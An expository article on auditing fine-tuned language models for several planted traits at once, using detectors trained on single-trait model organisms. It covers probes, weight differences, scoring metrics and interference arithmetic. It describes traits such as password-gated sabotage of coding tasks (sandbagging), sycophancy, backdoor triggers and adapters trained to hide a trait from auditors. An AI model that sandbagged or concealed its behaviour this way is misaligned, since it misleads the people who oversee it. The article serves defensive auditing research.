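# Detecting combinations of traits with detectors trained on single traits

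## What it means to detect several traits at once

Trait detection is the part of AI auditing that tries to establish what a model has learned from training. A trait is any behaviour, bias or hidden response learned this way, also called a "behaviour" or "quirk" in the literature. A detector is any method that takes a model, or some of its internal numbers, and returns the model's traits. Most detectors learn from examples, and most of those examples are labelled with a single trait, but a real model may have several.

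A model might flatter whoever talks to it and also fail coding tasks on purpose, solving them properly only when the prompt contains a password. A detector trained on single traits was trained on models that only flatter and models that only fail deliberately, but never on a model that does both. It might report both traits, only the flattery, because that appears in nearly every reply, or neither, because the combination resembles nothing in its training set. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 56 models with one planted trait each, includes similar traits in separate models. Some flatter, and others pass off hard-coded test answers as solutions to impossible coding problems.

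### Planted traits and the detectors that look for them

Developers first train a language model on a vast body of text, which sets its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Fine-tuning then continues the training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Nobody has a full list of the traits this process gives a commercial model, so nobody can check a detector's answers against it. Researchers therefore use model organisms, whose traits are known, at least in principle. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) describes these as language models that someone has deliberately fine-tuned to exhibit specific behaviours.

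The usual tool for planting a trait is a LoRA adapter (short for low-rank adaptation), a small set of added weights that changes a model's behaviour while the original weights stay fixed. For each weight matrix it touches, the adapter stores two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is the change: ΔW = BA. A matrix of 4,000 by 4,000 has 16 million entries, but a rank-16 adapter for it needs only 2 × 4,000 × 16 = 128,000. The change itself has a more general name, the weight difference. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, define it by subtraction, as the fine-tuned weights minus the pre-trained ones:

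τ = θ_fine-tuned − θ_pre-trained

Detectors come in four families.

- A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, that reads a property from a model's activations, the intermediate numbers the network computes between prompt and answer. The linear probe in *Telling FIBS* (2026) computes a score w·h/κ + b, where h is the activation vector at one layer and κ a fixed scale; training adjusts w and b and leaves the language model alone.
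- A trojan detector looks for a trait that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. *ToxScreen* (2026), a benchmark of roughly 800 such models, scores each method on whether it recovers the trigger.
- A self-reporting adapter is a second LoRA adapter that makes a fine-tuned model describe its own change in words, as Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) did in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*.
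- A weight reader takes the weights themselves as input and never runs the model. Han, Neri and colleagues (2026), in *W2T*, predict from an adapter's weights alone which kinds of data went into it.

### How traits come to be combined

The simplest way to give a model two traits is to put demonstrations of both into one fine-tuning set. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained fourteen models on data in which 38% of the examples showed a harmful behaviour, 37% showed an unrelated quirk as a distractor, and 25% were ordinary replies. For another fourteen models, examples of the harmful behaviour made up a quarter of the data, and examples of two distractors together made up half.

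A developer can also train a model on the traits one after another. The order then matters because a model that learns from dataset A and then from dataset B may lose what it learned from A, as *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models with Forgetting-aware Pruning* (2025) warns. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) studies transformers that first learned an artificial grammar and then trained on text lacking some of its rules. The old behaviour disappeared quickly, but the internal representation behind it deteriorated only after much longer fine-tuning.

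The remaining route needs no further training at all. Given two models fine-tuned from the same base, one can add both weight differences to the base, or average the two models with share λ for the first. Written out, the average is

λθ₁ + (1 − λ)θ₂ = θ_base + λτ₁ + (1 − λ)τ₂

so an equal average keeps only half of each weight difference, whereas plain addition keeps all of both. That may be enough to lose a trait. Some encouragement comes from Ilharco and colleagues, who added weight differences for eight image-classification tasks: pairs kept 98.9% of the specialised models' accuracy on average, and with all eight available the best combined model reached 91.2%. Those are skills in image models, though, and the experiment had no detector in it.

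In practice the routes overlap. Sheshadri and colleagues planted each trait with one adapter, froze it, trained a second adapter to stop the model from admitting to the trait, and then added the two adapters together. So strictly speaking, even these "single-trait" models have both a planted trait and a trained habit of concealing it.

### Four tasks that are easy to confuse

An auditor who asks whether a detector "works" on the flattering, failing model could mean any of four things.

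The easiest task is to detect that something is wrong with a model. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme, describes tests on sets of poisoned and benign models that score this separately from identifying the problem. One score measures how well a method separates the two groups, and another measures how closely the text it recovers matches the response the attacker planted. A detector can do well on the first score and still do badly on the second. Shenoy and colleagues ran their adapter on two models that had been trained to hide their abilities for an earlier auditing game. It reported some kind of deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging, in 33.0% of responses, compared with 15.8% for other misaligned models, but it mostly gave the wrong subject and the wrong trigger, both taken from its own training set. They write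 that the adapter is apparently picking up something "sandbagging-shaped", but acknowledge that some incidental feature of the models may explain the gap.

Naming one trait is harder. On the example model, a detector that answers "It flatters users" fully succeeds at this task, even though it doesn't mention the sabotaged code. When a model has only one trait, naming one trait is the same as naming them all, so an auditor can't learn from a benchmark made only of such models whether a detector can name every trait or just one.

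A detector that names all of a model's traits must also determine how many to name. A classifier that always returns exactly one label cannot do this, however accurate it is on models with one trait. The detector must output either a separate yes or no for each trait or free text that can list several.

Estimating shares goes further still, to claims such as that a model is 60% flattery and 40% deliberate failure. Such a claim has no clear meaning until the share is defined, for example as a share of the training examples or of the averaged weights. Neither is the same as how often the trait shows. A model trained on equal shares of data could easily flatter in every conversation but sabotage code only in the few where code comes up. Estimates of shares are also the most vulnerable to interference, the change that one trait's presence makes in a detector's score for another. A shift too small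 to hide either trait could still change an estimate from 60/40 to 40/60.

### Scoring the answers

Suppose a model has three traits: flattery, deliberate failure on coding tasks, and made-up citations. The detector chooses from a list of 14. Any-match scoring counts a success if at least one of the detector's guesses names a true trait. Per-trait recall is the fraction of the model's traits that the detector reports. *Exploring label correlations using decision templates for ensemble of classifier chains* (2026) gives the formula for ordinary multi-label classification as |y ∩ h| / |y|, where y is the true set and h is the reported set. A false report is a trait that the detector names but the model does not have. The same paper defines Hamming loss as the proportion of all yes-or-no decisions that are wrong.

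| Detector's answer | Any-match | Per-trait recall | False reports | Hamming loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery | success | 1/3 | 0 | 2/14 |
| Flattery and four absent traits | success | 1/3 | 4 | 6/14 |
| Flattery, coding failure and one absent trait | success | 2/3 | 1 | 2/14 |
| All 14 traits | success | 3/3 | 11 | 11/14 |
| No traits | failure | 0/3 | 0 | 3/14 |

Any-match scoring gives the first four answers the same score. Recall alone ranks the useless answer, which lists all 14 traits, at the top. Hamming loss ranks reporting no traits above the second answer, even though the second answer detected the flattery. Judging a detector on combinations requires looking at recall and the number of false reports together.

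Any-match scoring is reasonable when there is one trait to find and a human will follow up the leads, because a short list that contains the right answer is useful. Sheshadri and colleagues let an AI investigator submit ten guesses about a model, and Shenoy and colleagues allowed five in one of their tests. But a lucky match becomes more likely as the number of traits grows. Someone who picks five of the 14 traits at random will hit the one trait of a single-trait model 36% of the time. On the three-trait model, the same strategy produces a match 77% of the time, while expected recall stays at 36%. Free-text guesses, which both studies used, succeed by luck far less often, but they are still more likely to do so when a model has more traits. One-error, which *Applying an Ensemble Learning Method for Improving Multi-label Classification Performance* (2018) defines as how often the top-ranked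 label is not among the true ones, is stricter because it allows only one guess, but it also doesn't measure how many traits were missed.

False reports are harder to count than they look in the table. Shenoy and colleagues found that their adapters tend to report behaviours seen in training even when a model lacks them, and these reports are plain errors. But a base model also has quirks of its own, which Sheshadri and colleagues did not remove. They note that an investigator may find a real problem that nobody planted. A scorer with only the list of planted traits would mark that finding as false.

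### Checking that the traits are still there

The table also assumes that all three traits survived being combined. An expression check tests this by giving the combined model prompts that ought to bring out each trait. Wang and colleagues write the result as a rate:

r(M) = the average, over prompts x that should bring out the trait, of 1 if M(x) shows it and 0 if not

They also measure the rate on prompts that lack the triggering feature. This second rate is important for the coding trait, because careless merging could leave a model that fails coding tasks because it can no longer code, and it would pass a check that measured only failures. If the model solves the tasks when the password is present, its failures without the password are deliberate. Sheshadri and colleagues ran 50 scenarios on each of their models, had a language model grade the responses from 0 to 10, and compared the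 fraction scoring 5 or more with the rate for the untrained model. A combined model needs such a test for each trait separately, because a high average can hide the loss of one.

If the made-up citations vanished in the merge, the answer "flattery" identifies one of two traits, and its recall rises from 1/3 to 1/2 without any change in the detector. But a trait that is expressed less often may still be detectable. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) tracks a single trait through ten successive training steps in three lineages of models. From the first step to the tenth, the proportion of responses expressing the trait fell from 0.556 to 0.211, yet a probe still gave a positive reading on every prompt. If a detector names a trait that is fading or silent, an auditor who fears the trait could return would probably count the answer as correct, while a user who will never see the trait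 might not care. It seems best to report recall for expressed traits and list silent ones in a separate column.

### Why not train on every combination

A detector could be trained on every combination of traits in advance. The 14 traits in *AuditBench* form 91 pairs, 364 triples and, counting sets of every size, 2¹⁴ − 1 = 16,383 non-empty sets. For comparison, Shenoy and colleagues assembled 682 training models across all their categories, and Goel and colleagues trained their adapter on 4,660 much simpler models.

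Testing the pairs alone would be manageable, but there are many other combinations. Traits trained in sequence have an order, which makes 182 ordered pairs and 2,184 ordered triples. Blending each pair in steps of 10% gives nine mixtures per pair, or 819 in total. Checking all 16,383 sets, with fifty scenarios for every trait in each set, would require about 5.7 million graded responses, even without varying the traits' shares or the training method.

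Merging weights combines traits without further fine-tuning, which is how Ilharco and colleagues could try all 2⁸ subsets of their eight tasks. *WaXup* (Boëlle, Dixon and Ramé, 2026) applies the idea to self-reporting adapters, using 520 single-trait models to produce 16,778 descriptions of merged pairs as training data for the adapter. This is about an eighth of the 134,940 possible pairs, because only models of the same category were merged. In this experiment, they were always merged in equal shares. The adapter was trained on merged models and then tested on models with one planted trait each, which is the reverse of the auditor's problem.

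An auditor with a detector trained on single traits has to hope that it shows compositional generalization, the ability to handle new combinations of elements that were learned separately. If it does, the auditor would need only fourteen kinds of training model instead of 16,383.

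## Why a detector can miss a trait it knows: a worked example

A detector can be right about every single-trait model and still be wrong about a model with two traits. A little arithmetic shows how.

Suppose an auditor runs a fine-tuned model and its base model on the same prompts, averages the activations of each, and subtracts. The result, h, is a list of numbers, often thousands of them, that records how far fine-tuning has moved the activations and in which direction. If the model has one trait at full strength, h is that trait's own shift, v. The additive model is the assumption that the shifts of combined traits simply add up:

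h = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + noise

Here a₁ is the strength of trait 1. Both strengths are 1 if a developer adds two weight differences. If the developer averages two models instead, each strength is that model's share of the average. The same equation can describe weights instead of activations, with each v a weight difference. For a merged model's weights, the sum is exact because the developer built them that way. For its activations, the sum is only an assumption, since activations need not change in proportion to the weights. For a model trained on mixed data, the sum is an assumption for both weights and activations.

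A linear detector reports the trait if its score w·h, a weighted sum of the numbers in h, exceeds a threshold.

### Flattery plus one other trait

In this example, the activations have only two dimensions, the shifts are invented, and we ignore noise for now. Flattery moves a model from the base model's position at (0, 0) to v₁ = (1, 0). A detector trained to tell these two models apart will have w = (1, 0), so it gives the flattering model a score of 1 and the base model a score of 0. Its threshold is 0.5, halfway between the two scores, so it makes no mistakes on its training data.

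Three more traits also shift the activations by a distance of 1 each. Deference, the habit of giving way whenever a user disagrees, resembles flattery and has the shift (0.6, 0.8). Sabotage, deliberate failure on coding tasks, is unrelated to flattery and has the shift (0, 1). Rudeness partly undoes flattery and has the shift (−0.6, 0.8). None of the three appeared in the detector's training data.

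| Model | h | Flattery score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deference alone | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 | false report |
| Flattery and deference, equal average | (0.8, 0.4) | 0.8 | correct |
| 30% flattery and 70% sabotage, averaged | (0.3, 0.7) | 0.3 | missed |
| Flattery and rudeness, both at full strength | (0.4, 0.8) | 0.4 | missed |

Multiplying out the score separates the causes:

w·h = a₁(w·v₁) + a₂(w·v₂)

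The term a₂(w·v₂) is the interference from the other trait, and it is positive when that trait is deference. If flattery has share λ and deference has the rest, the score is 0.6 + 0.4λ, which never falls below 0.6. The detector therefore reports flattery at every share, including zero, so its correct answer on the equal average is not evidence that flattery is present.

With sabotage the interference is zero, so the score is just λ. The detector misses flattery because averaging has diluted it, and would find it only if flattery made up more than half of the average. In an equal average of three unrelated traits, each would score a third, so three such detectors, one per trait, would all miss their traits. An auditor could lower the threshold to 0.2, but then deference at little more than a third of its full strength would cause a false report of flattery.

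The detector misses the model's flattery because rudeness subtracts 0.6 from the flattery score. Both traits are at full strength, and the model may well flatter some users and insult others.

Interference also adds up across active traits. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (2026) analyses a decoder that scores each feature along that feature's own direction, and treats every other active feature as a source of interference. Suppose the directions of any two traits have a cosine of 0.3 (1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle and −1 opposite directions). Two traits at full strength then give an absent third trait a score of 0.6. A cosine of 0.3 is plausible, since *Personality Vector* (2025) reports cosines above 0.3 among ten weight differences for personality traits, and suggests that this overlap may interfere when the traits are merged.

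Some of the overlap may have little to do with the traits themselves. All ten models learned their personality from dialogue, so their weight differences may share a component c that reflects the training format. Write each shift as c plus a part u of its own. Averaging then gives

λ(c + u₁) + (1 − λ)(c + u₂) = c + λu₁ + (1 − λ)u₂

The shared component c keeps its full strength while the component specific to each trait shrinks. A detector that has mostly learned c will report its trait in any model from the same pipeline.

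### Cancelling the other trait

For flattery and deference, a better pair of detectors exists:

w₁ = (1, −0.75) and w₂ = (0, 1.25)

The flattery detector w₁ gives flattery a score of 1 and deference a score of 0.6 − 0.6 = 0. The deference detector w₂ does the opposite. Now average the two models with shares of 0.7 and 0.3:

h = 0.7 × (1, 0) + 0.3 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.88, 0.24)

The flattery score is 0.88 − 0.75 × 0.24 = 0.70, and the deference score is 1.25 × 0.24 = 0.30. These scores match the shares exactly. With a threshold of 0.5, the detectors would still miss deference, because cancelling the interference does not correct the dilution.

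Cancelling the other trait's shift makes the score noisier. If each coordinate of h has independent noise of the same size, the noise in the score is proportional to the length of w, which has grown from 1 to 1.25. In general, for two shifts of length 1 with cosine c, the cancelling detectors have length 1/√(1 − c²), which is 2.3 for a cosine of 0.9 and 7.1 for 0.99. *Adversarial Concept Search* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that a suitable linear decoder can recover even very similar features inside language models when there is no noise, but that recovery becomes fragile as the features' directions get closer.

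Exact cancellation also requires enough dimensions. Two dimensions are enough for two traits, but a third trait's shift would have to be a mixture of the other two. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng's *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* therefore distinguishes the claim that a model stores features linearly from the claim that a linear decoder can read them. With 14 traits and thousands of dimensions, an auditor probably has more than enough dimensions, so the noise is the more likely obstacle.

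To arrive at w₁, training needs examples of deferential models labelled "not flattery". If the training set contains only the base model and flattering models, nothing in it penalises a detector for responding to deference. This situation is common. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) notes that the usual methods fit each concept's direction in isolation.

In this example, adding deference as a negative example is enough for training to find the cancelling detector, without any combined models. On the line between the base model and the deferential model, the point nearest to flattery is (0.36, 0.48). A classifier that leaves the widest possible margin between positive and negative examples uses the direction from that point to flattery at (1, 0). That direction is (0.64, −0.48), a multiple of the cancelling detector (1, −0.75).

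The same recipe fails for rudeness. A rude model scores −0.6 on the original detector, further from flattery than the base model, so it has no effect on the margin. Training leaves w at (1, 0), and the detector still misses flattery in models that are also rude. One remedy is to train the detector to give exact scores of 1 for flattery and 0 for both the base model and the rude model. The solution is w = (1, 0.75), which gives the combined model a score of 0.4 + 0.6 = 1. This suggests that auditors should worry at least as much about opposed traits as about similar ones, since ordinary training does not correct for opposed traits.

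In the toy example, the original w happens to point along flattery's own shift, but real probes mostly don't align with their trait's shift. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) calls w the "filter", the direction from which a concept is easiest to read, and v the "pattern", the direction in which activations actually move. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) compares the two in 150 probes, which predict from activations whether a language model will solve a task. The median cosine between filter and pattern was 0.30 in one model and 0.23 in the other. The two can differ because a probe may put weight on some dimensions only to cancel noise in others. An auditor therefore needs to measure interference with w₁·v₂, the amount that the second trait's shift adds to the first trait's detector score, rather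 than with the angle between the two traits' shifts.

### When single traits are enough

Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, work out when this kind of training must succeed. They study image models, with concepts such as shape and colour, but the mathematics carries over. They consider k yes-or-no concepts, each with its own linear readout. Training a readout by gradient descent on the standard cross-entropy loss leads to the widest-margin direction. The smallest training set they consider has one anchor example and k others that each differ from it in a single concept. In an audit, that would be the base model and one model per trait, or 15 models for 14 traits.

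They prove that this training set is enough to make the readouts correct on all 2ᵏ combinations if the concepts' shifts add together and are at right angles to one another (orthogonal). An auditor needs this kind of generalization, from single traits to combinations. Any extra difference between a positive and a negative example is at right angles to the concept's own shift, so by Pythagoras' theorem it can only increase the distance between them. The closest pair therefore differs in that concept alone, and the widest-margin direction is the shift itself.

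Uselis and colleagues also prove a converse, that if the readouts work on every combination and give the same probabilities whichever valid training set is used, then the shifts must add up and be orthogonal. Requiring success with every valid training set is demanding, and they call the requirement of identical probabilities an idealization. But the toy example shows what the first requirement rules out. Training on the base model, flattery and deference gave the right detector. If the anchor is instead the flattering model, and the other two examples are the base model and a model with both traits at full strength, the widest-margin detector for flattery is again (1, 0), and deference alone again causes a false report.

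Uselis and colleagues show that without orthogonality, someone who can recover the separate shifts can still construct working readouts, but standard training may not find them. In the flattery and rudeness example, it did not.

The theorem covers only concepts that are either fully present or absent, so it does not rule out misses caused by dilution, which is an important gap for auditing. In the toy example, the detector misses flattery at a 30% share even though flattery and sabotage are orthogonal.

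Uselis and colleagues measured how closely the CLIP, SigLIP and DINO families of image models meet these conditions. A sum of separate concept parts explained 40–60% of the variation in the representations, compared with 12–42% for a random baseline, and the average cosine between different concepts was about 0.09–0.12. Models that fitted the sum better also did better on unseen combinations. However, the researchers trained their probes on a tenth of all combinations rather than on single changes, so this evidence covers only generalization from some combinations to others.

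Xu, Sethi and colleagues (2025), in *Delta Activations*, tested additivity in fine-tuned language models without using a detector. They fine-tuned models on five subjects (mathematics, code, medicine, law and common sense) and on all ten pairs of those subjects, then measured how each model's activations shifted from the base model's on five generic prompts. Each mixed model's shift was closer to the sum of the two single-subject shifts than to either one. The cosine similarity with the sum ranged from 0.59 for code and law to 0.81 for mathematics and medicine.

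This result gives the additive model limited support. At a cosine of 0.7, the part of the mixed model's shift that the sum fails to predict is about as long as the part it predicts. The sum can also be barely better than a single shift. The model trained on mathematics and code had a cosine of 0.73 with the sum, 0.70 with mathematics alone and 0.27 with code alone. Perhaps the mathematics shift was longer. If so, a trait with a short shift could be hard to detect in a mixture even when it made up half of the data. The experiment also tested subjects rather than hidden traits, and it cannot show how much each shift was diluted because a cosine ignores length.

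Even when the underlying task is perfectly additive, training can weaken a detector's response to combinations. Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024), in *When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?*, study models that receive two symbols with hidden values and must output the sum. In one case, at least one symbol in every training pair has the value zero, which makes this close to single-trait training. The models they analyse mathematically, called kernel models, learn the training pairs perfectly but underestimate new pairs by a constant factor:

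m = S/(1 − S)

S measures how strongly the internal representation encodes each symbol by itself. If S = 0.5, the representation encodes only the individual symbols, and m = 1. If S = 0.4, part of it encodes the specific pair, and m is about 0.67, because some of the model's weight is on features of training pairs that a new pair lacks. Lippl and Stachenfeld call this a "memorization leak", and found the same compression in deep networks trained on pairs of images. If a trait detector lost a third of its score in this way, it would still find flattery at full strength, but flattery at a 70% share would score 0.47, just under the threshold.

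An auditor can use the geometry to decide what to test. Lu and colleagues used the angles between single concepts to predict which combinations a language model would get wrong, without running the model on any combination. They predicted the model's own mistakes in tasks such as recalling facts in another language, so the method would need testing on trait detectors. Still, it would make sense to start with the pairs that have the largest interference, positive or negative.

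### One answer or several

So far each detector has answered for one trait. Many classifiers instead pass all their scores through the softmax function, which turns scores s₁, s₂, … into probabilities that sum to 1:

pᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + …)

Softmax makes the probabilities sum to 1, so raising one trait's probability lowers the others. If flattery and sabotage both score 5 and every other trait scores far lower, each gets a probability just under 0.5. A rule that reports only traits above 0.5 would report neither, and a rule that picks the top label would report only one. Softmax also depends only on the differences between scores. If flattery and sabotage both scored −5 and the rest scored far lower, each would again get just under 0.5, although the evidence for both would be far weaker.

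Independent outputs avoid this. Each trait's score goes through its own sigmoid function, 1/(1 + exp(−s)), so two scores of 5 become 0.993 each and two scores of −5 become 0.007 each. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025) describes concept detectors of this kind for image models, each with its own learned threshold. In *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025), Mueller, Lee and colleagues likewise trained a separate yes-or-no probe for each concept value in text.

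Softmax probabilities are not shares, even though they sum to 1. Softmax turns the recovered scores of 0.7 and 0.3 into 0.60 and 0.40. Multiplying both scores by ten keeps their proportions the same but changes the softmax probabilities to 0.98 and 0.02.

Softmax has one advantage for single-trait training, because every example of one trait automatically counts as a negative example for all the others. The deference case showed how much those negatives can help. With independent outputs, someone has to include them on purpose. Independent outputs work better for combinations, but they don't correct a bad w, so the original flattery detector would still give a false report on a deferential model.

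### When the shifts don't add up

Everything above assumes that two traits in one model are the same two traits they were separately. That can fail in several ways.

When two traits are combined, one can suppress the other. *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) derives conditions under which adding two trait directions to a model's activations makes it express both traits. If the directions are orthogonal, a moderate amount of each is enough. In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) added two directions at once to the language model Qwen3-8B, for all 171 pairs of 19 traits. They obtained each direction by contrasting responses that showed a trait with responses that did not, and had another language model grade how strongly each trait came through. Both traits survived in 64 pairs, one trait dominated in 67,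 and both fell by more than 20 points on a 100-point scale in the other 40. Each of those 40 pairs combined two traits that the model does not show by default.

Zeng and colleagues added the trait directions themselves, so the additive model held exactly at the layer where they intervened, but the traits did not add up in the model's behaviour. A detector reading that layer could correctly find both directions in a model that visibly shows only one trait, which is why combined models need an expression check. However, the experiment used both directions at the highest strength tested, and Zeng and colleagues did not compare them with random directions of the same length. Some of the losses may therefore come from intervening too strongly. Traits planted by fine-tuning might interfere with each other less.

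Traits can also share a trigger. If the same password is supposed to make a model both refuse a request and answer it with a false citation, the model can't do both, and its activations may reflect only the one it does. If the two traits always appear together, we can't separate them by observing that model alone. More generally, Mueller and colleagues point out that completely correlated concepts can't be told apart without further assumptions. Shifts learned from single-trait models could supply such an assumption, provided they stay the same when the traits are combined.

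Sometimes the label itself is wrong. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model fine-tuned to write insecure code then gave misaligned answers, such as violent recommendations, to 50% of unrelated questions. Controls trained on secure code gave none. On the paper's interpretation, the training had moved the model along a general "evil" direction. If two traits both work by moving a model in that direction, their shifts may be nearly identical, and a detector could not separate them without greatly amplifying the noise.

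Finally, two traits can merge into a new one. A model that flatters users and sabotages code might start to praise users' broken programs instead of fixing them, which neither single-trait model does. The equation then needs another term:

h = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + a₁a₂v₁₂

In a single-trait model either a₁ or a₂ is zero, so the new term vanishes, and no number of single-trait models would reveal its effect. If the flattery detector's score for v₁₂ is −0.6, the flattery score drops from 1 to 0.4 when both traits have full strength, even though v₁ and v₂ are orthogonal.

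## Images and sounds: learning from single labels, recognising several

Researchers in image and sound recognition have directly tested whether detectors trained on single labels can recognise several things at once, because combinations are easy to make by playing two recordings together or photographing two objects together. These detectors look for dogs, voices or hand movements, so the results are only analogies for an auditor looking for traits in models.

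"Training on single labels" can mean two things. In isolated training, each training input contains one thing, such as a dog on a plain background, and the test inputs contain several. With missing labels, the training inputs also contain several things, but each input has only one label, so a photo of a dog on a sofa is labelled only "dog". *One2multi Learning* (Tian, Gong and colleagues, 2026) draws the same distinction.

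A model organism with exactly one trait is an isolated example. If it also has a few unlisted quirks, it is an example with missing labels. Trait detectors probably learn from both kinds, since base models have quirks too.

### One label out of several

To study missing labels, Cole, Mac Aodha and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Label Learning from Single Positive Labels*, took four image datasets with complete labels and kept only one true label, chosen at random, for each training image. The test images kept all their labels. The training images therefore still showed combinations of traits, as the test images did, but each was labelled with only one.

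The difficulty is that no training image has a confirmed negative. If training ignores the deleted labels, a classifier can reach a perfect score by giving every category a probability of 1. The usual remedy is to assume that every unlabelled category is absent. With L categories, predicted probabilities f₁ to f_L, and one label c, the loss for an image is

loss = −(1/L) × [log f_c + the sum of log(1 − fᵢ) over every other category i]

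For the image of the dog on the sofa, this loss penalises the model for correctly predicting "sofa". Before the division by L, a probability of 0.9 for "sofa" adds 2.3 to the loss, compared with 0.1 for a probability of 0.1.

Cole and colleagues tried several ways to soften the penalty. One reduces the weight of the assumed negatives so that together they count as much as the single positive. Another, label smoothing, replaces the targets 1 and 0 with 0.95 and 0.05. Their most elaborate method, ROLE, keeps a running estimate of every missing label and trains the classifier's predictions and the estimates to match. Because the two could match and still be wrong, ROLE also pushes the known labels to stay positive and the average number of positives per image to match an expected number.

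The scores below are mean average precision. For each category, all test images are ranked by the classifier's score, and average precision is higher when the images containing that category are closer to the top. The networks were fine-tuned end to end.

| Labels for each training image | VOC | COCO | NUS-WIDE | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All labels | 89.1 | 75.8 | 52.6 | 32.1 |
| One positive and all true negatives | 87.1 | 70.5 | 46.9 | 21.3 |
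| One positive, the rest assumed negative | 85.1 | 64.1 | 42.0 | 19.1 |
| One positive, best method | 88.2 | 69.2 | 51.0 | 20.3 |

The second row separates two sources of loss. On COCO, deleting positive labels lowers the score by 5.3 points, and wrongly treating them as negatives lowers it by another 6.4. On CUB, almost all of the loss comes from the deletion. CUB lists bird attributes, with more than 30 per image on average, so keeping a single label discards nearly all of them.

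False negatives did less harm when Cole and colleagues trained only a linear classifier on frozen features. On COCO, the gap between training with all labels and assuming that missing labels were negative was 7.7 points instead of 11.7. They suggest that false negatives do more harm when they can also corrupt the features. This is mildly encouraging for probes, which leave the language model unchanged.

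Cole and colleagues had an easier task than an auditor would, for two reasons. They had full labels, which they used to tune their methods on validation images and to calculate the expected number of positives from the training set. They also chose which label to keep at random, whereas people tend to name whatever stands out. *Seeing Beyond the Obvious* (2026) builds harder versions of the same datasets, for example by keeping only the label of the largest object. In model organisms, the conspicuous trait would be something like flattery, which shows in nearly every reply. Sabotage that appears only in coding tasks could then go unlabelled in every model that has both traits.

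Later methods have narrowed the gap on some datasets. *Hyperbolic Structured Classification for Robust Single Positive Multi-label Learning* (2025) reports scores on COCO of 70.9 for ROLE and 73.2 for SPLC, a newer method. On CUB the two methods score 20.4 and 20.0, so there has been little progress where images have dozens of labels. *One Positive Label is Sufficient* (2022) derives an unbiased estimate of the fully labelled loss from single positives, which supports its title in theory, but the CUB scores suggest that single positives are not yet sufficient in practice.

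### Training on one source, testing on several

The most extreme result for isolated training comes from muscle signals. For *Fast and Expressive Gesture Recognition using a Combination-Homomorphic Electromyogram Encoder*, Smedemark-Margulies, Bicer and colleagues (2023) put electrodes on the forearms of ten people, who made four wrist movements, four finger gestures and all 16 combinations of a wrist movement and a finger gesture. One part of the classifier identifies the wrist movement (or none) and the other identifies the finger gesture (or none). When trained on a person's single gestures, the classifier was right on 90% of that person's single gestures and 1% of their combinations. Random guessing among the 25 possible answers would be right 4% of the time.

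A classifier that also trained on real combinations got 58% of them right, so the combinations were learnable. The features were not obviously the problem either, because the network that produced them had already trained on other people's combinations.

The labels are a likely cause. Every training example of a wrist movement is labelled "no finger gesture", and every example of a finger gesture is labelled "no wrist movement", so the training data imply that the two cannot occur together. *A Multi-label Classification Approach to Increase Expressivity of EMG-based Gesture Recognition* (2023), by the same group, had predicted poor accuracy on combinations.

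Trait detectors could easily have this problem. Suppose a linear flattery detector has one positive training example, flattery at (1, 0), and one negative, sabotage at (0, 1). The widest-margin direction is then (1, −1) with a threshold of 0, and a model with both traits at full strength, at (1, 1), scores 0, right on the threshold. Adding the base model at (0, 0) as a second negative changes the direction to (1, 0), and the detector then finds flattery in the combined model. The gesture experiment had no recordings of a hand at rest, the equivalent of the base model. Its classifier was non-linear, so this example is only a sketch of what may have gone wrong there.

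The 1% score may also understate how well the classifier recognised individual traits, because an answer counted as correct only if both parts were right. A classifier that named the wrist movement in every combination but never the finger gesture would score 0%, despite a per-trait recall of one half.

In *Serialized Output Training for End-to-End Overlapped Speech Recognition*, Kanda, Gaur and colleagues (2020) overlaid audiobook readings and measured how speech recognition errors changed as the number of voices grew. They used the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words as a percentage of the words spoken.

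| Speakers in the training data | Errors, 1 speaker | Errors, 2 speakers | Errors, 3 speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.7% | 68.5% | 92.7% |
| 2 | 16.7% | 16.5% | 55.2% |
| 1 and 2 | 5.7% | 18.6% | 59.7% |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 5.4% | 17.3% | 34.3% |

The recogniser trained on one speaker does so badly in the first row partly because it produces only one transcript. Even a perfect transcript of one voice would miss half the words of two speakers and two thirds of the words of three. Interference from the other voices is still serious after subtracting those missing words. If we assume that the recogniser follows one voice and that everyone speaks for the same length of time, its error rate on that voice is about 37% with one competing speaker and 78% with two.

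The recognisers in the other rows can write several transcripts one after another, with a marker between speakers. They also did badly with more speakers than they were trained on. A recogniser trained on one and two speakers made errors on 59.7% of the words when there were three. But networks can sometimes handle more sources than their training data contained. In *Learning and generalization of compositional representations of visual scenes* (2023), a network trained on scenes of up to three digits in different positions identified the digits in scenes of four.

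Kanda and colleagues also tested whether a larger recogniser, trained on speech from one to three speakers, could count the speakers. It was right for 99.8% of single speakers, 97.0% of pairs and 74.2% of trios, and nearly all of its mistakes on trios were undercounts. A trait detector that writes a free-text list might similarly stop before listing every trait.

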